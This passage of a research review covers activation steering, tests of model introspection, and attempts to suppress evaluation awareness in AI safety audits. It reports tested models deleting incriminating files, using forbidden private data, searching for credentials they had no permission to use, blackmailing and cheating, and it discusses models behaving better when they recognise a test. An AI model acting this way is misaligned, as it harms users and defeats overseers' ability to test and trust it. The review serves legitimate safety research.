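When there was an injection, Llama was almost as likely to attribute the effect to the prompt as to the injection, so its answers are a poor guide to what happened. They are still somewhat related to it, since Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, although the rates varied widely between concepts. Other models did worse; Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "neither" on nearly every trial.

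The gaslight prompt is also an imperfect way to create an anomaly. It tells the model to bring up the concept, and the model can easily comply by claiming to have an injected thought about it. Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best at layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early may act much like a change to the input words, which would make the two manipulations unusually hard to tell apart. Lindsey's best results came from much later layers, in Claude models that Singh and colleagues couldn't access.

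They don't conclude that models lack introspection. They use the word in a strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as states, and even a perfect score on the three-way test wouldn't establish that. Suppose steering makes hidden-state vectors longer, and a feature that responds to length makes the model write "my activations were altered". The report would be accurate, but the feature would work like any other detector in the network. This is a good reason not to treat accurate reports as evidence of self-awareness, but it doesn't undermine Lindsey's narrower finding that the injection caused the report.

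Singh and colleagues found a more basic flaw in another kind of introspection test, in which a model learns from examples to predict labels calculated from its own hidden states. A simple classifier that received only the vectors for the input words did as well as the model or better. Success on those tests therefore doesn't require any information about the hidden states beyond what can be inferred from the text.

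### Pointing to the altered text

Later studies avoided yes-or-no questions by asking where the injection was. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) gave models ten labelled words and added a concept vector to the hidden state of one of them, or of none. The text was always the same, and the team scored only the first token of the answer, so the models couldn't use their own writing as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

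| Model | Right position, after an injection | Answered "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The models did far better than chance, but the test used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Some of the results behind the averages were also poor. When the ten words had number labels in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13.3% of the time. Random vectors of the same length gave accuracy below chance, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the models' success.

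Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other affects which position it names. The team counts detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't translate that change directly into an answer. Part of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore about what to call the ability.

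Finding the right position may not require much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues added vectors to OLMo 3 32B's representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also trained a linear classifier to find the altered sentence from the hidden state at the point where the model would answer. OLMo 3 32B is an open model with public copies from many stages of training. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

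The classifier found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. Attention spreads a trace of the injection to later tokens whether or not the network has been trained, and a trained model may only need to learn to read that trace. The finished model's accuracy also depended heavily on the injection layer, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

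A model can also fail to report an edit that other methods detect easily. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered hidden states, attention heads and SAE features in eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. In two of the models, a linear classifier detected the edits from hidden states with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. Ferrara concludes that current open models can't introspect on such changes. This is too broad, because the largest of the eight had 15 billion parameters, and Lederman and Mahowald found that much larger ones could detect some changes. For small models, a classifier trained on hidden states is a far better way to detect steering than asking the model.

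## Steering in safety tests, and side effects in fluent text

Developers also use steering to check how far they can trust their safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers therefore steered Claude models away from hidden states that seemed to represent being tested, and checked whether they behaved worse. The check works only if the steering changes little else, and other changes are hard to notice in fluent text. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment on an open model. Vectors for unrelated subjects changed the result as much as a vector meant to represent being tested.

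### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, this complicated the work of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's tests included 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong in its own interest, such as deleting evidence. It mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and never took the wrong action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) also reports that SAE features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text had become more active on such scenarios during training. The model might therefore have behaved well because it recognised the scenarios as artificial.

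The researchers steered against 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between hidden states at the last token of two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisier than one averaged over many pairs.

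The team chose the steering strengths by hand, looking for large effects without obvious damage, and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts. Every vector made the model mention tests less often, but the effect on its actions varied between tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
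| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the 100 scenarios, most vectors produced misaligned actions at rates of 0% to 5%. The team also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones, which reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. A vector with a true rate of 3% would produce none in 100 scenarios about 5% of the time, so the smallest increases are weak evidence individually, but a rate of 8–9% is hard to attribute to chance.

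The random features were a less fair comparison for the four vectors made from prompts. The team gave all the SAE features the same length but multiplied the prompt vectors by one shared number, which left their lengths different. A longer vector disturbs the model more, and the tests with random features don't show what effect a disturbance of that size would have.

One of the prompt vectors contrasted an AI "undergoing testing" with one having a conversation. Without steering, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against the vector, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files without first discussing the deletion. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. If it weakened the model's reasoning,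 the deletion is an artifact of the edit and is weak evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

The team also steered the model in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, using a lower strength because the original strength degraded the text. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, much more than steering random features did. In one conversation, the steered model wrote that using some private data would break the rules, then used it anyway. It could still state the rule, so a test of its knowledge would probably have missed the change. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

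Some evidence came from unsteered text, so side effects of steering can't explain it. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention testing, the activation of four of the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It also noted that even the steered model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

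### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used more systematic settings for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes four vectors, all made from contrasting prompts. Anthropic made two by averaging over various system prompts that did or didn't indicate an evaluation, and the other two from the testing and fiction pairs it had used for Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, it also made vectors from the differences between paired sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

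The researchers took each vector from every layer and steered all the layers at once. They scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of a hidden state in the middle layer, then used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled or otherwise strange output negligible. But the changes at successive layers can add up, so the total change may have been much larger than a tenth of that length.

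Only the testing-versus-conversation vector clearly increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. Steered with it, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The increase was largest for cooperating with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other intended vectors and the comparison vectors had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned actions stayed near zero under every vector, as did sycophancy and helping to deceive users.

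The team also ran two tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology. Neither the evaluation vectors nor vectors for refusal changed the scores significantly. This suggested that the steering hadn't damaged the model's ability to answer, and it gave no sign that the model had been deliberately underperforming because it recognised a test. But the questions were multiple-choice, so, like MMLU, they could miss damage to longer text.

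The near-zero results are harder to interpret because the steering left some awareness in place. The researchers took hidden states from 50 random tokens in each blackmail transcript and had another model describe them in words. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being in an evaluation. By this measure, steering substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate was still fairly high. The measure is sensitive to false alarms, since about 64% of transcripts would count as aware if 2% of descriptions mentioned an evaluation by mistake.

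Anthropic also acknowledges that a rise in misuse under steering may not predict what happens after release. The model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. If so, it would also wonder this with real users, and steering against the thought would remove a safeguard that normally works.

### A book on a shelf

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, a large model with public weights. They used a blackmail scenario from the same family of tests and steered all layers at once. They checked the steered model's abilities with MATH (mathematics problems) and BFCL (correct use of software tools). Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that some comparison vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vector did.

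One of these vectors came from two sentences, one about placing a book on the bottom shelf and the other about placing it on the top shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led the model to blackmail. When it was steered towards the top shelf, the model often said that it was in an evaluation, and it didn't blackmail anyone. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because the same vector had opposite effects in its two directions.

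A simple approximation shows how an unrelated vector can do this. Let s be the log-odds of blackmail, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of no blackmail. For a small steering strength m,

s(h + mv) ≈ s(h) + m(g·v)

where g is the direction in which changing the hidden state h raises s fastest. The vector v has no effect only if g·v is zero, and two sentences about a book may differ in ways that overlap slightly with g. Changing the sign of m reverses the effect. Suppose the unsteered model blackmails half the time and m(g·v) is 2. Adding the vector raises the rate to 88%, and subtracting it lowers the rate to 12%. The approximation doesn't explain everything the team saw, since some effects changed direction as the strength increased.

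The GLM-5 result particularly weakens the evidence from Opus 4.6, where one of the four intended vectors had a clear effect. If there were four intended and four comparison vectors, and the two kinds were no different, the largest effect would come from an intended vector half the time. Running more audits wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of vectors. The testing-versus-conversation vector also came from a single pair of sentences, like the shelf vector, so it may contain just as much that is unrelated to its label.

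Smith concludes that labs should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, but using many more of them seems better. Without the shelf vector, the evaluation vector's effect on GLM-5 would have looked specific. A few dozen unrelated pairs would show how much the blackmail rate varies between arbitrary vectors, so researchers could check whether the intended vector stands out. The Institute's team still thought that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect of evaluation awareness, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them.

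They also tried vectors meant to change what the model believed a test was for, such as making it believe the test measured its ability instead of its safety. In preliminary results, these were at least as effective as vectors that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

### Models whose deployed behaviour is known

Nobody knows how Claude or GLM-5 would act in a scenario it fully believed was real, so researchers can't check a steered result against the right answer. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, by Tim Hua and colleagues, avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently in tests. The model learns a harmless habit of adding type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a piece of Python code expects. The researchers first trained it on documents saying that it uses type hints during evaluation but not during deployment,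 then trained it further so that the habit developed in a way that might occur naturally.

The researchers had designed the model to use type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, so they knew that code without them was the deployed behaviour. Adding a steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation and made it act as if deployed during a test. This is the best evidence that the method can work as intended. But type hints are a narrow habit that the researchers had tied to evaluation on purpose. A decision about blackmail depends on many other things a vector could disturb, such as how carefully the model reasons.

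A later experiment of the same kind was less favourable to steering vectors. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model produces a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors worked less well. A line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect than the first line, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

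A prompt is easier to interpret than a vector because anyone can read what it adds, but a capable model may not treat it as true. Testers can also make the test itself less suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

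All these tests assume that the model doesn't treat the steering itself as a sign that it is being tested. Rivera and Africa showed that fine-tuning can teach models to detect some steering vectors, but this doesn't mean that models without this training use such signs when deciding how to behave.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Steering can have surprising side effects, both in how much they change a behaviour and in whether they increase or decrease it. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, sometimes took destructive actions while working on code, such as deleting files without being asked. Anthropic collected real transcripts where this happened, cut each transcript off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times under different steering vectors.

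| Vectors added | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | less | more |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | more | fewer |
| Careful personas, such as perfectionist and cautious | more | fewer |

A developer who wanted a calmer assistant might add the "peaceful" vector, get pleasant and fluent replies, and never connect the vector with missing files. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, and that it usually notices the risk when it does. The changes in the model's thinking fit this explanation, but they don't mean that it feels calm or afraid.

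The team also looked for the same pattern without steering. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before similar points where the model paused to think, while negative and careful vectors were less active. This makes it less likely that steering created the pattern, but the study used an earlier version of the model that had more of these problems than the final one.

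Another result shows why a feature's label is a poor guide to whether adding the feature will increase or reduce a behaviour. In one transcript, an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for credentials that it had no permission to use. Adding more of the feature strongly suppressed the searching, because the model began to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Subtracting the feature also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary methods instead and never considered the risky one.

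In some other cases, moderate steering increased the bad action and stronger steering reduced it, well before the text became incoherent. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the action and the idea that it is wrong, so a little steering makes the action more likely and a lot triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors closest to the feature support this, since all were negative and intense, but the overlap was small (a cosine of 0.13 for the top three).

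### The newest Claude models

Anthropic's recent work relies more on reading hidden states than on changing them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this method, they found cases in which Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. Reading hidden states does not change the model's behaviour, but the descriptions can include invented details.

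By November 2026, Anthropic was using tools that read hidden states to score awareness across its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Such a score means that the readings link the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether for better or worse. Steering was supposed to measure that effect, which a better count of aware transcripts does not do.

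Changing the prompt can show roughly how much a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a line chosen because it seemed especially telling, so it doesn't give a general rate. But it shows that believing in a test can now change a Claude model's behaviour a great deal, and the difference can't be a side effect of a steering vector because none was used.

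### Measuring what else changed

Steering is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves others unchanged. Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide this into three requirements. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same when they should. Robustness specificity means that those related behaviours also stay the same under less familiar conditions, including when someone deliberately tries to get around them.

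When a vector is meant to stop a model refusing harmless questions, a general test checks whether the model still writes well and solves problems, and a control test checks whether it still refuses harmful requests. A robustness test checks whether it still refuses those requests when they are disguised. Goyal and Daumé found that steering largely passed the first two kinds of test but failed the third. The usual tests alone would therefore have missed that the edit made the model easier to misuse.

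*SteeringControl*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, introduces a benchmark that measures side effects across a wider range of behaviours than earlier work, which had mostly tested truthfulness or reasoning. It applies steering methods to bias, harmful output and hallucination, then measures secondary behaviours such as sycophancy and everyday moral judgement. The wider range matters because steering can change behaviours with no obvious link to the target, as when steering Anthropic's pro-life feature changed Claude's answers on immigration.

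The choice of prompts matters too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests a vector for refusal and one for disagreement on 120 related prompts each, where the behaviour should increase, and on 100 unrelated prompts, where it shouldn't. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.46 for refusal and 0.39 for disagreement on related prompts, and 0.08 and 0.12 on unrelated ones. Because the scores on unrelated prompts start low, a large rise is easy to detect if the model starts refusing or disagreeing with everything. The test also tracks the change in perplexity, so it can distinguish this failure from broken text.

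The result also depends on the kind of comparison vector. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. A commenter on the post repeated the experiment and also tested separate vectors for the evaluator and the grading criterion, as well as a vector of random numbers. The table shows some of the trait scores at a strength of 0.3.

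| Vector | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 34 | 21 | 19 |
| Original | 62 | 34 | 30 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 44 | 37 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 27 | 21 | 13 |
| Random numbers | 78 | 31 | 23 | 24 |

The random vector changed each score by at most 5 points, while the evaluator vector more than doubled power-seeking. The part concerning the evaluator therefore seems to cause most of the harm, although the reader describes the work as rushed. A random vector is also an easy comparison to beat, because it spreads over all directions, including many the model hardly uses. The difference between two real sentences, such as the shelf vector, lies in directions the model does use. A study that compared its evaluation vector only with random vectors could easily have missed the problem found on GLM-5.

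Side effects can also depend on how a model was trained. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested whether steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour also produced a second. Steering did so after fine-tuning had linked the two, but not in the original model. A vector for the second behaviour could produce it directly, so the negative result wasn't simply because steering couldn't produce that behaviour. Each condition used only ten questions with one answer each, too few to detect a weak link. Even so, a vector that passes a specificity test on one version of a model needs testing again after further training.

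Testing at a single strength isn't enough either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each worked for their own task but produced a third, unrelated task when added together. Hewitt designed the training to find such cases, so the results don't show how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way. But they do show that we can't assume doubling a vector gives more of the same behaviour, or that two vectors found safe separately are safe together.

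## Why strong edits produce incoherent text

In the Eiffel Tower Llama, the humorous persona and most of the other cases so far, strengthening the edit first produced more of the intended behaviour and then gibberish. The usual explanation is that a large edit creates hidden states unlike those the later layers processed in training, so those layers handle them badly. This off-distribution account is plausible and has some experimental support, but it doesn't specify which property of the unusual states causes the incoherence. Studies from 2026 have looked at the size of the change, its effect on related features, shifts in attention, and errors that build up as a model generates text based on its own earlier output.

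### Preference and utility

A steered model can fail to produce a concept because its tendency towards the concept is too weak or because it no longer writes sensible text. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to measure these two problems separately. Preference is the model's tendency to produce a concept rather than its opposite, and utility is the chance that it gives a valid answer of either kind. If someone asks for a restaurant review, a glowing review and a scathing one are both valid, but a string of food words is not.

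For each question, the researchers take a matched pair of answers, A_p with the concept and A_n with its opposite, and calculate the probability that the model gives to each:

preference log-odds = log [P(A_p) / P(A_n)]

utility log-odds = log [(P(A_p) + P(A_n)) / (1 − P(A_p) − P(A_n))]

(At one point the paper prints P(A_n) twice in the sum, but its appendix has the correct version.)

Suppose the positive and negative answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 before steering. The preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.10, and the utility log-odds are log (0.4/0.6), or −0.41. Strong steering then changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.001. The positive answer is now 20 times as likely as the negative one, so the preference log-odds rise to 3.00. But the combined probability of the two answers falls from 0.4 to 0.021, which lowers the utility log-odds to −3.84. A test that only compares the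 two answers would show a large improvement, even though the model would now rarely give either of them.

The utility measure is stricter than its definition suggests, because it treats everything except the two chosen answers as a failure. If steering makes the model favour a different but equally good restaurant review, the measured utility falls even though the output is no worse. Any exact long answer also has a tiny probability, so the researchers sometimes average the log-probability over the tokens. The result is then a typical token probability rather than the chance of a valid answer. Two such probabilities can add up to more than 1, which leaves the utility log-odds undefined.

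### A curve for the decline

Xu and colleagues varied the strength m of steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to an MLP weight matrix in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. All three kinds of edit produced similar curves. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions, although a small nonzero m sometimes raised it slightly.

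To explain these shapes, the researchers assume that hidden states for ordinary text occupy a limited region, and that the later layers work well only near it. Steering moves a hidden state along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. A factor D between 0 and 1 represents how well the later layers can still use the state:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the normal region, L sets how far the state can move from there before D drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. Each takes one value for positive strengths and another for negative ones. The two log-odds are then

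preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

where α measures how closely the steering direction matches the direction for the preference. The utility formula has no αm term because the researchers assume that steering towards a concept affects utility only by making the hidden state harder to use.

With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, D is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. If α = 1 and β and b are zero, preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at those strengths, so even the wanted behaviour peaks and then weakens. The Eiffel Tower Llama followed this pattern when it stopped mentioning the tower at strengths above 10.

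The table shows how well the curves fit the data, measured by R². A value of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. Each range covers both models and the training methods, with values averaged over three datasets. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted the curves to one set of questions and tested them on another.

| Edit | Preference, same data | Utility, same data | Preference, new questions | Utility, new questions |
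|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.53 to 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| MLP weights | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −3.79 to 0.27 | −1.14 to 0.89 |

The curves fit the original data very well, but those for weight edits often fail on new questions. Some of these failures may be noise, because one of the three datasets had only eight new questions per concept.

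Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove the off-distribution account. Each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and each utility curve has eight, enough to follow most smooth rises and falls. More importantly, the researchers didn't measure how far the steered states were from the normal region. They inferred D from the same decline in output that D is supposed to explain. Any damage that grows steadily with steering strength would produce a similar curve.

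### Training for both at once

The two measures are still useful as training targets. Xu and colleagues used them to design SPLIT, a method that trains an edit with the loss

loss = λ_p L_p + λ_n L_n + γ max(0, θ − (L_n − L_p))

where L_p is −log P(A_p) and L_n is −log P(A_n). The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term penalises a preference below the target θ. With a target of 3 and the earlier starting preference of 1.10, the penalty is 1.90γ, and it disappears once preference reaches 3. Training then has no reason to push the concept any further.

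The next table gives overall AxBench scores on ten concepts. Ordinary training adjusts the edit so that the model reproduces example answers. RePS is the preference-based method that Wu, Yu and colleagues developed in 2025. The unedited models scored about 0.5.

| Model | Edit | Difference of means | Ordinary training | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering vector | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
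| Gemma 2 9B | LoRA | – | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MLP weights | – | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Steering vector | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | – | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MLP weights | – | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

SPLIT came first in four of the six comparisons and RePS in the other two. With only 80 test questions, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise, so the only clear gains are for LoRA on Qwen and the steering vector on Gemma. These results don't favour the off-distribution account over other explanations. SPLIT's loss rewards likely answers directly and doesn't measure how unusual a hidden state is, so the method would work whatever caused the damage.

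### Making steered states more normal

A better test of the off-distribution account is to make steered states more typical and see whether the text improves. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a diffusion model, the kind of network that image generators use to turn noise into a picture. The researchers trained it on one billion hidden states from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to teach it what normal states look like there.

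One method adds a steering vector to the language model's internal state, then mixes the result half and half with random noise. A diffusion model removes the noise in 20 small steps. Because it has learned to produce only normal states, it tends to replace the unusual parts of the steered state while keeping its general content. The language model then continues from the cleaned-up state.

The team tested this correction on 500 SAE features and three persona vectors. At the same concept strength, the corrected states produced more fluent text. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat "the determination of the method for" over and over. With the correction, it wrote an odd but grammatical sentence recommending the "National Association of Official Testing Methods". In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, the correction helped most when the steering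 vector was at least as long as the average hidden state. The off-distribution account predicts this, since longer vectors should push states further from normal.

This is good evidence that unusual hidden states cause some of the incoherence, because the comparison holds the strength of the concept fixed. The correction also does little harm without steering. On ordinary text, it raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when an SAE rebuilt the hidden states. But the diffusion model changes everything unusual about a state at once, including its length and its mix of features, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. The correction also treats each token separately, so it can't fix a state that would be normal elsewhere but doesn't fit its place in the sentence. The improvement is limited too, since both versions scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency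 in the team's side-by-side examples of an evil persona.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested the account on much simpler questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average hidden states for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week. A straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside of the loop, where the model's states rarely fall. If the loop were a circle, the line between opposite points would pass through its center, which is equally far from every day.

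Researchers moved a model's hidden state from one day of the week to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the loop that the days' hidden states form. Along the loop, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages. The researchers also searched for hidden states that would make the answers change in a natural order, and the states they found traced the curve.

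The researchers controlled the path directly, so the path must be what caused the different outputs. But the method needs a concept whose values form a known curve, and each answer is a single word. Nobody knows what the curve for sarcasm would be, or whether following one would keep a long reply coherent.

### The size of the change

Adding a vector can weaken information that it doesn't directly change. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before attention and again before the MLP. In the first section's example, adding 10v changed (3, 4) to (13, 4). The second number is still 4, but the state's length has grown from 5 to 13.6. After rescaling to length 1, the second number is 0.29 instead of 0.80, so the next layer receives that information at just over a third of its former strength.

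Some methods instead rotate the hidden state towards the steering direction, which keeps its length at 5 but doesn't avoid the problem. Rotating (3, 4) to point the same way as (13, 4) gives (4.78, 1.47). After rescaling to length 1, the second number is again 0.29, so the next layer gets the same input under either method. The methods differ only when the layer adds its output to the residual stream, because the same output changes a state of length 5 proportionally more than one of length 13.6.

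Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, controlled direction and length separately:

h_new = β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here s is the steering direction, u is the direction of the component of h perpendicular to s, and both have length 1. The number γ sets how closely the new state points along s, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The number β multiplies the original length ‖h‖, so β = 1 is a pure rotation. The experiments covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The edits were made three-quarters of the way through the layers, to steer towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text.

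Classifiers that saw only a hidden state's direction detected these concepts about as well as classifiers that saw the whole state. Those that saw only its length did hardly better than guessing. This suggests that γ, not β, should control the concept. The steering results were consistent with this, since changing β from 0.9 to 1.2 moved scores on the intended behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

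Length had a large effect on general ability. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, raising the length parameter β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on Wikipedia passages by a factor of about 1.8. The passages were existing text, so a model couldn't score well by repeating itself. The best length may be greater, because 1.2 was the largest value tested and it gave the lowest perplexity every time at that setting.

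This comparison changed only the length of the state, so it tests whether length has a causal effect. The result counts against the simplest version of the off-distribution account. Making a state 20% longer than the original should, if anything, make it less normal, yet the model predicted ordinary text better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for information other than the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with the rescaling step, since the other information makes up the same share of the rescaled state whatever β is. The later layers may instead respond to the unusual direction with faulty outputs, which would matter less when added to a longer state. The study doesn't test this.

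Length is also only part of the explanation. Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring each state's original length after ordinary addition barely changed the results. Rotating every token's state by the same angle also preserved length, but gave much higher perplexity at large strengths. The two methods distribute the change differently across tokens, which evidently matters too. Extra length doesn't always help either, as the models whose weights grew over thousands of fact edits showed.

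### Features that overlap

An edit also changes other features whose directions overlap with its own. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, published a method in May 2026 that tries to limit this. They give every possible change a cost:

cost = (h_new − h)ᵀ Σ (h_new − h)

COAST fixes the length of the new hidden state and how closely it points along the steering direction, then searches for the state that meets both conditions with the smallest penalty for changing the original. The penalty is weighted by a matrix Σ, the average of hhᵀ over hidden states h from ordinary text, so it is larger along directions the model uses more. (ROME uses a similar matrix to keep its weight changes away from common keys.) If the penalty were the same in every direction, the result would be a plain rotation.

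The researchers steered models to comply with harmful requests and measured how much accuracy the models lost on six general tests. In Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between their cost measure and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every test, and they conclude that the measure reliably predicts damage. But they produced its different values by varying the steering strength. Almost any measure that grows with strength would also correlate strongly with falling accuracy, so this is weak evidence that overlapping features cause the damage.

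Comparing COAST with plain rotation is more informative because they differ mainly in the weighting by Σ. The table gives averages, in percent, over the whole range of steering strengths.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, rotation | Harmful requests answered, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
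| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

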